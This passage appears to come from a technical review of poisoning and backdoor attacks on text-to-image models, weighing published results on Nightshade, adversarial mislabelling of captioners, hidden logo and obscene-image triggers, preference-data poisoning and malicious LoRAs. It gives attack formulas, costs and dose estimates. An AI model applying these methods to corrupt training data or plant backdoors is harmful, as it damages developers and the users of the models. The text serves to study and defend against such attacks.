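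In these experiments, the poisoned pictures also all pulled a word towards the same wrong subject. The adjustments to the model's weights add up if every picture pulls "dog" towards cats, but partly cancel if others pull it towards buses or lamps. For the same reason, the attacker makes the pictures of the wrong subject with an image generator and a plain prompt such as "a photo of a cat". These pictures tend to be typical examples and vary less than photographs from the web.

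What hides the mismatch is a small change to the pixels, called a perturbation. The attacker takes a real photograph x of a dog and a generated picture xₐ of a cat, and looks for the perturbation δ that solves:

minimise over δ: D(F(x + δ), F(xₐ)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ p

F is the image encoder of a generator that the attacker can download. It converts an image into the grid of numbers that the generator would receive. F(x + δ) is the grid for the altered dog, F(xₐ) is the grid for the cat, and D measures the distance between them. The smaller the distance, the more the altered dog's grid resembles the cat's.

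The limit p keeps the change from being seen. Without it, the best solution would be to replace the dog's pixels with the cat's, which would make the image dirty-label poison. A very low limit leaves the encoded picture close to the original, so the poison has little effect. Shan and colleagues measured the size of δ, written ‖δ‖, with LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. LPIPS tolerates changes in busy textures that would stand out on a plain background.

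A computer solves the problem by repeatedly calculating which tiny pixel changes would bring the two grids closer, making them, and bringing the result back within the limit if it exceeds it. The attacker then posts the altered photograph with an accurate caption. In the training formula given earlier, x₀ is now close to a cat's grid while the caption still describes a dog, so the model learns from a mismatched pair even though a person would see a dog photograph with a matching caption.

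### Success with fewer pictures

On all four models, 50 Nightshade samples produced success rates of 70 to 80 per cent, and 200 produced more than 84 per cent. The crude attack had needed 750 pairs to reach about 85 per cent on the pretrained models. Nightshade was probably more effective because its captions and destination pictures were consistent with one another, while the crude attack used whatever captions and pictures were available. Nightshade also disguised its images, which the crude attack did not, but the disguise probably didn't add to its strength.

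The success rate also misses some of the damage at low doses. Some images that CLIP still recognised as the right concept were malformed, including a dog with six legs. Of the images CLIP recognised as correct, the raters found 40 per cent usable after 25 poisoned samples and 20 per cent after 50. Shan and colleagues claim that fewer than 100 samples can "completely control" the output of a prompt in SDXL. That claim is too strong, because the success rate records only whether the model failed to draw the right concept.

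An attacker seldom knows which generator will be trained on the picture, so the researchers also computed the poison with one model and trained another on it. With 200 poisoned samples, the success rate fell but stayed at 72 per cent or more for every combination of the four models. The perturbation therefore isn't specific to one encoder. However, DeepFloyd generates pixels directly, while the other three models train on the compressed grid. If poison made for their encoders also works on DeepFloyd, fooling the encoder can't be the whole explanation.

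### Spread to related words

Poisoning one word also corrupts the images a model generates for related words. An attack on "dog" will also spoil images for "puppy", "husky" and "wolf", even if none of the poisoned captions contains those words. The text encoder represents related words with similar numbers, so a generator that learns a new response to one word's numbers will respond in much the same way to similar ones.

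Shan and colleagues measured how poisoning one concept in SDXL affected 2,000 concepts, grouped by the distance of their text-encoder embeddings from the poisoned concept's. After 100 poisoned samples, images for the five or so nearest concepts were classified as wrong about 76 per cent of the time, and those for the next 13 about 69 per cent. The rate was 22 per cent for the next 52 concepts. For the remaining 1,929 it was 5 per cent, which may be little more than the classifier's ordinary error. Tripling the number of poisoned samples to 300 raised the rate for the group of 52 to 55 per cent but barely changed it for the most distant concepts.

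Because the damage spreads to related words, a user who gets a bad picture for "dog" can't simply try a synonym. The spread also makes the attack easier to notice, because a developer who tests a few hundred common words has a fair chance of finding an affected one, even without testing the word that the attacker chose.

Later papers often repeat the finding without testing it. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, attributes the spread to the shared structure of the embedding space, but its evidence that the spread occurs is Nightshade's own evaluation.

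### Making the captioning model write the false caption

Recaptioning defeats the crude attack, but Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* that an attacker can exploit this step. They altered a picture of a statue so that the captioning model described a cat. The developer's own pipeline then pairs the statue with the wrong caption, and a generator trained on enough of these pairs draws statues when asked for a cat.

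They first checked how common machine captions are by reading the documentation of 13 generators released between 2022 and 2024. Three, including SDXL and FLUX, had no useful documentation. Among the rest, every model from DALL-E 3 in 2023 onwards used machine captions. All of these captions, except those for OpenAI's and Google's models, came from captioning models that anyone can download.

The optimisation looks like Nightshade's, but it starts from the other picture and aims at a different model:

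minimise over δ: D(φ(y + δ), φ(x)), subject to |δ| < ε

Here y is a picture of the destination (the statue), x is a picture of the target (the cat), and φ is the captioning model's image encoder. The limit ε applies to each pixel separately. Once φ gives the altered picture of the statue nearly the same numbers as a picture of a cat, the rest of the captioning model writes a normal description of a cat.

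Nightshade depends on an image encoder that behaves like the victim's. For adversarial mislabelling, the attacker needs to know the captioning model instead, and many developers name theirs in their technical reports. The attacker doesn't need to know the generator, because any generator will learn from a picture of a statue with a false caption.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on three public captioning models, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. They counted an attempt as successful only if the caption named the target, did not name the destination, and matched the target picture better than the destination picture. The attack succeeded on 71 to 73 per cent of pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and 89 to 93 per cent of those from a collection of detailed photographs. They suggest that it worked better on the photographs because a detailed picture has more places to hide a perturbation than a picture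 of an object on a white background. Asking the captioning model for a short caption, a detailed caption or one without speculation barely changed the success rate.

The researchers then trained generators on the falsely captioned pictures, poisoning 25 concepts at once. The table compares these pictures with ordinary dirty-label pairs, for which they used the same pictures without the perturbation and wrote the false captions themselves.

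| Generator | Training | Pairs | Poisoned share | Success, adversarial mislabelling | Success, dirty-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | From scratch | about 500,000 | about 2.5% | 97% | not reported |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Continued | 12,500 | 25% | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | Continued | 12,500 | 25% | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | Continued | 12,500 | 25% | 99% | 100% |

The success measure was again the share of images that CLIP did not recognise as the target. An unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 9 per cent, so the figures include some failures that poisoning did not cause. In many images, however, the model had drawn the destination concept, such as sunflowers in response to a prompt for a cow.

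The main reason for caution is that a quarter of the continued-training data was poison, a share no outsider could expect to achieve in a large web dataset. Each concept had 125 poisoned pairs, or 1 per cent of the data. Shan and colleagues' crude attack on pretrained models needed a similar share, with about 1,000 poisoned pairs among 100,000 enough for a success rate above 90 per cent. The similarity suggests that 125 pairs were enough because the update was so small, and that the same number would have less effect in a larger update.

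Poisoning 25 concepts together may also have raised the success rates. Shan and colleagues found that simultaneous attacks on different prompts can degrade a model as a whole, and the table gives success rates only for the 25 poisoned concepts. Some of the model's failures could therefore come from general damage rather than from the poison aimed at the concept in the prompt.

Smaller amounts of poison still had a clear effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The attack's success rate was 58 per cent with 25 poisoned pairs per concept, 82 with 50, 87 with 75 and 89 with 100. (The 58 per cent comes from the paper's table, but its text gives a figure above 60.) Since 9 per cent of images were wrong even without poisoning, 25 pairs spoiled just over half of those that would otherwise have been right. Even 25 pairs per concept added up to 625 across the 25 concepts, or 5 per cent of the data.

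Wu and colleagues also conclude that their altered pictures are more potent than ordinary dirty-label poison. They suggest that the perturbation increases the training loss, so the model changes more at each step. Their results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 fit this, at 95 per cent for the altered pictures and 85 per cent for dirty-label poison. But the two methods are nearly equal on SDXL, and dirty-label poison is slightly ahead on FLUX. Each rate is an average over ten images for each of 25 concepts, so one percentage point is two or three images. A safer conclusion is that the altered pictures work about as well as openly mislabelled ones, which is still a problem for a developer who relies on machine captions to remove mismatches.

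### The result against commercial captioning services

An attacker who can't download the captioning model has a harder task. Perturbations made for one public captioning model fooled others less than 1 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues then optimised each picture against eight public image encoders at once, reasoning that a picture that fooled all eight would be more likely to fool a ninth. The resulting pictures fooled LLaVA 73 per cent of the time and BLIP-3 81 per cent, but CogVLM only 19 per cent, probably because its encoder is newer and was trained differently from the eight.

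The researchers sent the same kind of picture to two paid services. Microsoft's Azure service miscaptioned 42 per cent of the pictures and Google's Vertex service 45 per cent. The researchers then continued training Stable Diffusion 2.1 on only the miscaptioned pictures and measured how often it failed on the poisoned concepts. It failed 73 per cent of the time with Google's captions and 82 per cent with Microsoft's. The "high attack success (over 73%)" against commercial models in the paper's abstract refers to these failure rates, not to the share of pictures that the services miscaptioned.

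Keeping only the successes is realistic, because an attacker could do it too. Microsoft sells captions to anyone for $0.60 per thousand and Google for $1.50, and the method needs about five queries per picture. At the measured success rates, an attacker would have to make roughly 280 to 300 pictures to get 125 that work. But the attacker has to guess which service a developer uses, and a picture that fools the service may stop working after an update.

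The test was also narrow, using four pairs of concepts that the researchers had picked because their basic attack worked best on them. If they again generated ten images per concept, 73 per cent is about 29 images out of 40, and the results for Google and Microsoft differ by about four images. Wu and colleagues reported the weakness to both companies, and Microsoft replied that it judged the work to have no security impact.

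These training runs used only poisoned pictures that the captioning model had already captioned wrongly, and the pictures did not go through a developer's filters. A filter that compares each picture with its caption removed all the poisoned pictures in the basic attack, but hardly any once the researchers designed the pictures to pass it.

### Tests by other researchers

Shan, Wu and two others co-wrote both the Nightshade paper and the mislabelling paper, and they are developing a version of the mislabelling attack for artists to use. They have published code for both attacks, and nothing suggests that the measurements are wrong. But they would like the attacks to work, and they chose the concepts, the training sets and the measure of success in both studies.

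Independent training experiments are scarce. The clearest is in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) at Korea University, Microsoft and KAIST, who needed a working attack to test a defence. They continued training a pretrained diffusion model on 10,000 LAION-Aesthetics images and varied the share of Nightshade-poisoned samples. With Stable Diffusion's standard image encoder, the model was easy to attack even at low shares. In one example, a prompt for a cake produced a car.

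The experiment also supports the account of how Nightshade works. The researchers retrained only the image encoder, so that it gave an altered picture nearly the same numbers as the original. The generator then resisted the poison, as expected if the perturbation acts mainly through the encoder.

The replication by Lee and colleagues has limits. Their update set was a tenth the size of the one Shan and colleagues used, so 100 poisoned samples made up about 1 per cent of it. They also counted an attack as successful if the CLIP similarity between the generated image and its prompt fell below 0.25. Wu and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.31 for ordinary pictures with machine captions, and note that developers usually discard pairs only below 0.2. Different versions of CLIP give different scores, but an image that scores 0.24 for a cake prompt may show a mediocre cake rather than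 a car.

The two groups also disagree about what a person can see. Wu and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible at a limit of 16 steps per pixel on the usual 255-step scale, while Lee and colleagues describe a limit of 15 steps as clearly visible. The descriptions could both be fair, since the pictures and methods differ, but "imperceptible" is a judgement rather than a measured property. Wu and colleagues also report that limits as low as about 4 steps sometimes fool captioning models.

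Differences between the versions of Nightshade complicate replication. The published research code, *nightshade release*, limits the change to each pixel, according to its notes, while the app for artists limits the perceptual change, measured by LPIPS. Pictures made with the code give more stable results but are more visibly altered. Nightshade's developers also advise against testing it with DreamBooth or LoRA, two methods of fine-tuning on a few pictures that take little compute, because these are not full model training. A home test with LoRA that shows no effect therefore doesn't refute the published results, which also don't establish that the app's pictures would damage a hobbyist's LoRA.

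Outside researchers have done more work on detecting Nightshade pictures than on training with them, and *LightShed* reports catching 99.98 per cent.

### Image generators of 2025 and 2026

The newest generator in these experiments is the first version of FLUX, from August 2024. There appears to be no published test of Nightshade or adversarial mislabelling on a generator released in 2025 or 2026, so the only way to judge how far the results apply to newer generators is by what has changed in the models.

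The last step of both attacks probably still works on newer models. FLUX, which uses the transformer design common among them, was at least as easy to poison as the older Stable Diffusion models.

Nightshade's disguise is less certain to work on Mage-Flow, whose encoder compresses pictures differently from Stable Diffusion's. Shan and colleagues showed transfer only among four models from 2022 and 2023. Two years after the first results, Wu and colleagues wrote that clean-label poison made for one model is likely to have little effect on others. This is hard to reconcile with the 72 per cent figure that some of the same people had reported, and they offer no new measurement to explain the change. Machine captions also remove one of Nightshade's advantages, because the attacker no longer chooses a caption that concentrates on the target. The altered picture of a dog still gets a correct caption,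 but that caption may also mention the sofa and the weather.

Nobody seems to have published an attempt at adversarial mislabelling against the captioning model that Mage-Flow's developers use. That model is from the Qwen3-VL family, whose weights are public, so an attacker could optimise against it directly, as the researchers did with LLaVA and CogVLM. An attacker who couldn't do so might do badly, judging by the 19 per cent success rate against CogVLM.

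Training sets have also grown far beyond those in the experiments. Mage-Flow's fine-tuning uses 150 million pairs, so an attacker would need 1.5 million poisoned pictures to reach the 1 per cent share that worked for a single concept in the small updates. But if a company adapts an open model to its own catalogue with 10,000 scraped images, an attacker would need only 100 poisoned pictures to reach the same share, which Lee and colleagues tested.

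## Experiments that plant hidden triggers, logos or copied works

An attack that corrupts a model's output for the word "dog" is easy to notice, because anyone who asks for a dog gets a bad picture. Other attackers aim to keep the model working normally while adding a behaviour they want, such as putting a company's logo in users' pictures, reproducing a copyrighted painting, or producing an obscene image in response to a trigger.

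Researchers have made attacks of all these kinds work, but many require more than posting pictures online. Some require access to the human judgements that developers use to tune a trained model, and others require control of the training program. The access an attack needs determines which access control could stop it. A paper's title is a poor guide to the access needed, because several attacks that their inventors call poisoning also change the training code.

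### Attacks that need only images and captions

Pan, Yao and colleagues tested what an attacker can do to a diffusion model by changing only its training data in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2024). They used BadNets, an older attack on image classifiers in which the attacker stamps a small pattern on some training pictures and gives them the wrong label. The classifier later mislabels any picture with the pattern.

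The researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion's training data in the same way, without changing the training procedure. In one dataset, ImageNette, which has ten classes of photographs, they chose "garbage truck" as the target. They stamped the pattern on pictures of other things and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck". None of the pictures of real garbage trucks had the pattern.

The researchers poisoned 10 per cent of the dataset. When they asked the model for a garbage truck, 54 per cent of the images showed something else with the pattern on it. Another 19.4 per cent showed a garbage truck with the pattern, a combination that was not in the training data. Only 26.1 per cent were normal.

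Although only 10 per cent of the dataset was poisoned, all the poisoned pictures had the same caption, so they made up 49.6 per cent of the pictures captioned as garbage trucks. A model that reproduced those proportions would draw the wrong object about half the time, which is close to what happened. With 5 per cent of the dataset poisoned, the poisoned pictures made up 33 per cent of those with that caption, and 33.8 per cent of the generated images showed the wrong object with the pattern.

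More surprisingly, the pattern also spread to correct images. It appeared in 73.4 per cent of the generated images, well above its share of the training pictures with that caption. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. When they poisoned only 1 per cent of the dataset, most of the marked images showed the right object, so light poisoning mainly adds an odd patch to otherwise correct pictures.

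Images for other prompts hardly changed. The poisoned model had an FID of 22.88 and a clean one 22.91. FID estimates how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones (lower is better).

The pattern appears in the model's output and the user never supplies it, so this attack isn't quite a backdoor. An ordinary phrase produces the wrong images, as in the dirty-label attacks on "dog", so accurate machine captions would remove most of the damage. When the researchers paired the pattern with correct captions, the model drew the right objects but still reproduced the pattern more often than it occurred in the data. They consider this effect too weak to count as poisoning in the usual sense.

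### Logos that appear without being asked for

An advertiser could benefit from a model whose pictures match their prompts but also carry a logo. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) hid logos in training images without changing the captions. The attack relies on a known fault of fine-tuning: a model learns to repeat anything that keeps appearing in the pictures but not in the captions. In a first test, they fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, which the captions never mentioned. The model then put the toy in pictures for prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene".

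The attack uses a program that finds a place where a logo would look natural, such as the side of a backpack, and redraws that part of the picture to include the logo in a matching style. The caption remains accurate but doesn't mention the logo. Reviewers who saw edited and original pictures mixed together seldom picked out the edited ones.

The researchers fine-tuned SDXL on two datasets, one of 3,000 varied images made with the Midjourney generator and one of 78 tarot cards. They also tested two triggers on the larger dataset. For the first, only the captions of the poisoned pictures contained the phrase "4K, high quality", which many users add to their prompts out of habit. For the second, only pictures of backpacks had the logo. The table shows how often the logo appeared in generated images.

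| Share of training images with the logo | No trigger, 3,000 images | No trigger, 78 images | Trigger "4K, high quality" | Trigger "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | not tested | not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% | not tested | not tested |
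| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% | not tested | not tested |

Without a trigger, the attack is inefficient. A quarter of the training images had to contain the logo before it appeared in about one in ten generated images. Someone who posts pictures on the web could not reach that share of a large dataset. But Jang and colleagues consider an attacker who uploads a complete dataset to a sharing site and can put the logo in every picture. The attacker must then persuade someone to train on it, so the most useful control is a rule about whose datasets a developer accepts.

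With a trigger, the attack needs far fewer poisoned pictures. Poisoning 5 per cent of the larger dataset, or 150 pictures, with the trigger phrase worked about as well as poisoning all 3,000 without it. Only the poisoned captions contained the phrase, so no clean picture trained the model to draw anything else in response to it. Victims also type this phrase themselves, without knowing that it is a trigger.

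The poisoned models otherwise behaved normally. The score for how well images matched their prompts fell from 0.314 to 0.313 on the larger dataset, and the score for matching the tarot style fell from 0.880 to 0.872. The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, where logos appeared in 24 to 45 per cent of images.

The logos can also spread from one model to another. When the researchers fine-tuned a second model on images generated by a poisoned one, it drew the logo at a similar rate to a model trained directly on the same share of poisoned pictures. Developers who train on generated images are therefore also at risk.

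### Copies of protected works

Two attacks from 2024 make a model reproduce a particular copyrighted picture. According to Jang and colleagues, one of them, SilentBadDiffusion (by Wang, Shen and colleagues), spreads pieces of the picture across many training images, and the model recreates the whole when given the right prompt. An attacker might do this to expose a developer to a copyright claim.

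Lu, Yang and colleagues altered unrelated pictures so that a model personalised on them would generate a copyrighted picture, according to Jang and colleagues. The method resembles Nightshade's.

Both attacks would probably defeat a filter that compares each training image with a list of protected works. In SilentBadDiffusion, no single image contains the whole work, and in the attack by Lu and colleagues, the copy is visible only after encoding. The developer would have to look for fragments that belong together, or run the comparison on the encoded images.

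### Triggers hidden in a guide picture

The triggers described so far are words, because a prompt is usually the only input a user gives the model. ControlNet is an add-on network that lets the user guide the result with a picture, such as an outline drawing, so an attacker can hide a visual trigger in the input, as in BadNets.

In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) used their employer's logo as the trigger. To make each poisoned example, they placed the logo in the corner of a photograph, computed the outlines of the combined image, and paired those outlines with an obscene image. After training, the model was supposed to produce that obscene image whenever it received an outline drawing containing the logo, whatever the prompt. They used 1,000 training images from each of two collections, ImageNet and a set of celebrity faces. They counted an attack as successful if a classifier labelled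 the output obscene and the output closely resembled the intended image.

| Images and base model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet, Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Faces, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| Faces, Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

Only two of the four results support the paper's conclusion that the attack has a success rate above 90 per cent with 1 per cent poison. For faces on Stable Diffusion 2, the rate fell from 98 to 74 per cent when the amount of poison rose fivefold. There is no obvious reason for more poison to weaken the attack, so the results probably vary considerably between training runs.

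The experiment also gave the attacker more help than someone who only contributes data would have. Lapid and Dubin stopped training once the attack worked on all 50 held-out examples, but a contributor can't choose when training stops. They also used the same obscene image in every poisoned pair. Many developers remove duplicates or filter out nudity, and either step would probably delete nearly all of these pairs.

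They assume that victims will download a finished ControlNet from a site such as Hugging Face. In that case, the attacker has done the training and can use any amount of poison, so the result for 1 per cent poison matters only to someone who trains a ControlNet on data from strangers.

They also say that the poisoned ControlNets work normally without the trigger, but they measured no clean ControlNet for comparison, so they could have missed small losses of quality. A user can also disable the backdoor by accident, because the trigger had almost no effect when the researchers set the ControlNet's influence on the image below 0.4 on a scale up to 1.

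### How an attack can give itself away

Most of these studies test normal behaviour on prompts that have little to do with the trigger, so a good average can hide damage to prompts that resemble the trigger. Yixin Wu and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025) poisoned models so that harmless prompts produced unsafe images. They found that the effect spread to prompts they had not targeted, as with Nightshade.

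A trigger's effect can spread to similar phrases and reveal the attack, so a developer who suspects a phrase should also test its near-synonyms. A trigger that nobody would use by chance, such as a logo in the corner of an outline drawing, is harder to find this way.

### Poisoning the data for human preferences

Many developers tune a trained generator on human preferences. People choose the better of two images made from the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more images like the chosen ones. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025, revised 2026), Duan, Yao and colleagues surveyed 14 generators and found that all five with public technical reports since August 2025 used this kind of tuning. They then attacked this tuning with a method they call BadReward.

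Each example in the preference data consists of a prompt p, the preferred image x₊ and the rejected image x₋. In one common method, the developer first trains a reward model r, which gives a score to an image for a given prompt. Training minimises the average of:

loss = −log σ(r(p, x₊) − r(p, x₋))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred image scores well above the rejected one, so the reward model learns to score images as people would. The developer then tunes the generator to produce images with high scores. A second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and tunes the generator directly on the comparisons.

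Suppose an attacker wants prompts with the word "old" to produce people in eyeglasses. An attacker who controls the votes can simply add comparisons in which the person with glasses always wins. Duan and colleagues also tested an attack in which the attacker can only submit pairs of images and honest annotators vote on them.

In this version, the pair consists of a poor image and a good picture of an old person without glasses. The attacker has slightly changed the good picture's pixels so that an image encoder represents it almost identically to a picture of someone with glasses. The optimisation resembles Nightshade's, but it targets the reward model's encoder, or the generator's own encoder if the developer uses DPO. Annotators choose the better picture, and the reward model learns to give high scores to images with glasses when the prompt says "old".

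The researchers tested the first step with human annotators, who preferred the altered picture in 91.7 per cent of 120 pairs and flagged only one of the 120 altered pictures as suspicious. Keeping only the comparisons on which annotators agree would therefore tend to keep the poisoned ones.

For the training experiments, the researchers added about 900 poisoned comparisons to a dataset of 44,900, a rate of 2 per cent. They tested six combinations of trigger and concept on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using two tuning methods on each. Three vision-language models judged by majority vote whether each image contained the concept. In 22 of the 24 cases, the concept appeared in 41 to 97 per cent of the images. With "old" as the trigger and eyeglasses as the concept, tuning SDXL with DPO raised the rate from 27 to 97 per cent.

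Both failures came from trying to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in an anime style. This worked in 15.6 per cent of images with DPO and 2 per cent with the reward model. The unpoisoned model drew no anime cats in 256 attempts. A reward can only reinforce what the model sometimes produces, so Duan and colleagues suggest that the reward model had almost nothing to reinforce. DPO doesn't need the model to produce the concept first, but it may still work poorly for images far from what the model can draw.

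On ordinary prompts, the scores for matching the prompt and for appeal changed by at most 0.6 per cent. The researchers drew these prompts at random from the clean data, so the test provides little evidence about prompts close to the triggers.

Controls on the main image dataset would miss this attack because the poisoned pictures are in a different dataset, which often comes from a different supplier. The developer may also have finished filtering the main dataset months before. But the attack is demanding, because the attacker has to know which encoder the developer uses and get image pairs in front of the annotators. Knowing the encoder is plausible, since many reward models use public ones. Duan and colleagues assume that the attacker can reach the annotators and don't claim to have verified it. A developer who generates both images in-house and asks outsiders only for votes would block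 the version of the attack that relies on honest annotators, but dishonest annotators could still vote falsely.

Preference tuning can also undo earlier poisoning. The researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that prompts for a "joker" produced images of Donald Trump. The effect gradually faded when they tuned the model on clean preferences, but they used joker prompts for the tuning. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would probably include few prompts that contain it, so the backdoor might survive.

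### Attacks that need control of the training program

Pan and colleagues examined five early backdoors in diffusion models and found that all five changed the training objective as well as the data. Three of them (BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion) also changed how the finished model generates images.

BadDiffusion shows why the training code matters. Its model learns to predict the noise ε that the training program has mixed into a picture. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, give its training loss, in which the right answer depends on the example:

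clean example: the model should predict ε

poisoned example: the model should predict ε + cₜ·r

Here r is the attacker's trigger pattern and cₜ is a number that depends on how noisy the picture is. The training program computes the answer, so an attacker can't add cₜ·r to it by posting a picture or changing a caption. The attacker has to edit the program or be the one who trains the model.

These backdoors are also hard to use, because to trigger one the attacker has to put the pattern into the random noise from which the victim's model starts an image. Aiken and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot access that noise on somebody else's computer, and conclude that such attacks have little practical value.

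TEMPO-Diffusion is their attempt to remove this obstacle. The attack begins with an altered dataset, but the attacker must also control training. The attacker's program adds the trigger to the noise at selected stages and changes the picture that the model should reconstruct. The attacker then uploads the finished model for others to download.

The backdoor activates by chance in some ordinary images, so the attacker never has to supply the trigger. With standard sampling, it activated in 2.7 to 28.5 per cent of images for the chosen class and at most 0.3 per cent of images for other classes. The models were small and generated images from a fixed list of classes, such as traffic signs, rather than from written prompts. The intended victim uses the images to train another system, such as a program that recognises road signs, which then learns the attacker's pattern.

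A more likely danger for users of text-to-image models is the poisoned add-on. Hobbyists share millions of small files called LoRAs, each of which teaches a large model a character or a style. If W is a table of weights in the original model, a LoRA supplies two much smaller tables, B and A, and the user's software computes:

new weights = W + α·B·A

The user chooses α, the strength of the effect. A LoRA is often between 2 and 200 megabytes. People routinely merge several and upload the result as a new LoRA.

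Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, built LoRAs that work as advertised but also have a hidden function. One kind inserts a political figure's face into heroic pictures, and another produces obscene images when the prompt contains a secret key. The attacker trains the LoRA on their own computer and might offer it as a free copy of a popular paid one.

Chen and colleagues report success rates of about 100 per cent on Civitai and Liblib, two large sharing sites, and that the hidden behaviour survived more than five merges. Someone who merges a poisoned LoRA with a clean one and shares the result therefore spreads the attack without knowing it. According to the researchers, the sites check preview pictures and descriptions but have no tools to look for malicious behaviour in the weights.

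A developer who inspects every training image could still install one of these model files, because any poisoned images stayed on the attacker's computer. A company could reduce the risk by limiting who can add model files to its systems and by testing each file before use, though a test is unlikely to include the secret key.

### What the percentages mean in pictures

The datasets in these experiments differ so much in size that the shares of poisoned data are hard to compare, so the table converts those shares into numbers of poisoned examples.

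| Attack | Training data | Share poisoned | Poisoned examples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Branding, no trigger | 3,000 images | 25% | 750 | 10.5% |
| Silent Branding, no trigger | 78 images | 50% | 39 | 21.3% |
| Silent Branding, trigger phrase | 3,000 images | 5% | 150 | 45.5% |
| ControlNet | 1,000 images | 1% | about 10 | 64–98% |
| BadReward | 44,900 comparisons | 2% | about 900 | 2–97% |

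The ControlNet results are alarming for someone who trains on 1,000 downloaded images, because one person could make ten poisoned pictures in an afternoon. Like the results for attacks on ordinary prompts, they don't show that an outsider could poison a large company's main training run.

Small training runs also repeat their data many times. Lapid and Dubin allowed up to 100 passes through the dataset, so the model could have seen ten poisoned pictures a thousand times in all. Jang and colleagues measured their results after 20 passes through the larger dataset and 50 through the tarot cards. Ten pictures would probably have less effect in a run that used each only once or twice.

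People who train on small datasets can look at every picture, which would immediately expose the obscene images in the ControlNet attack. Checking by eye would be less useful against Silent Branding. In that experiment, reviewers who looked at the pictures one by one, knowing that some were manipulated, still missed most of the logos.

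## How many poisoned images an attack needs

Ten poisoned pictures can be enough when someone trains a model on 1,000 images. A poisoned "dog" picture competes mainly with the clean pictures of dogs, because a model learns very little about dogs from a picture of a kitchen. An attacker therefore probably doesn't need to poison the same 1 per cent of a dataset with hundreds of millions of images, which would take millions of pictures.

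The number of poisoned images an attacker needs depends on how many clean examples of the targeted concept the dataset contains. Experiments support this for training sets of about a million image-text pairs. Estimates for the largest datasets are only extrapolations, and range from about a thousand images to several hundred thousand, depending on the concept.

### Concept sparsity

Shan and colleagues use the term "concept sparsity" to mean that a huge dataset can contain few examples of any one concept. They measured it by checking how often each noun appeared in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million image-caption pairs by their count. "Dog" appeared in about 0.1 per cent of the captions, and more than 92 per cent of the nouns each appeared in less than 0.04 per cent, or fewer than 240,000 pairs.

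Counting only the captions that contain "dog" understates how many clean images a poisoning attack on that word must compete with, because a picture captioned "a puppy" also helps the model draw dogs. The researchers therefore made a second count that included nouns whose text embeddings lay within a fixed distance of the original word's. They based that distance on how far apart synonyms usually are. With related nouns included, "dragon" rises from 0.049 to 0.104 per cent of the pairs, and "portrait" from 0.17 to 3.28 per cent.

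The count that includes related words is the better guide to how hard a concept is to poison. In a test of the dirty-label attack on 15 objects, the success rate correlated strongly with that count and only weakly with the count of the word alone. The type of concept also matters. The same attack worked better on art styles than on objects, perhaps because a style affects the whole picture and an object only part of it.

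### The 2 per cent ratio

To find out how much poison it takes to overcome a given amount of clean data, Shan and colleagues used the model they had trained from scratch on a million pairs. They added clean pictures related to the target concept, then looked for the number of Nightshade pictures (which look correct but encode as something else) that pushed the success rate above 90 per cent. That number grew linearly with the number of related clean pictures, and on average it was 2 per cent of it:

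poisoned pictures needed ≈ 0.02 × r × N

Here N is the number of pairs in the dataset and r is the share of them related to the concept.

In the original million pairs, the average target concept had 2,260 related clean images, and 2 per cent of that is about 45. This is probably too few, since 50 Nightshade images gave success rates of only 70 to 80 per cent in the same paper. The 2 per cent figure and this result are compatible if an attack needs some minimum number of poisoned images, even when there are almost no clean ones, plus a number equal to a small fraction of the clean ones. The ratio of poisoned to clean images needed would then be above 2 per cent for rare concepts and below it for common ones.

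The 2 per cent figure also applies only to Nightshade. The crude dirty-label attack needed 1,000 poisoned images to reach a 92 per cent success rate on this model, equal to 44 per cent of the number of clean images (2,260).

Continued training is a different case. If a developer updates a model on 100,000 new pairs and 0.1 per cent of them mention dogs, the update contains about 100 clean dogs, so 100 poisoned pictures match them one for one. That is close to what the researchers tested on SDXL, where 100 Nightshade pictures gave an 85 per cent success rate and 200 gave 96 per cent. (The paper's appendix puts the update at 50,000 clean pairs, which would halve the number of clean dogs.)

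The 2 per cent ratio gives poor estimates here. It predicts that two poisoned pictures would be enough if it is applied to the update alone, which no experiment supports. It predicts almost 20,000 if it is applied to the earlier training data, where the average concept had about 986,000 clean pictures. The actual number is much closer to the number of clean dog pictures in the update.

The third case is a model trained from scratch on all 600 million pairs. Those pairs include about 624,000 pictures for "dragon" and its related words, and 2 per cent of that is roughly 12,500. No experiment has tested this extrapolation. The table repeats the calculation for other concepts that Shan and colleagues measured.

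| Concept | Share of pairs, with related words | Clean pictures in 600 million | 2 per cent of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Anime | 0.036% | 216,000 | 4,320 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| Face | 0.85% | 5.1 million | 102,000 |
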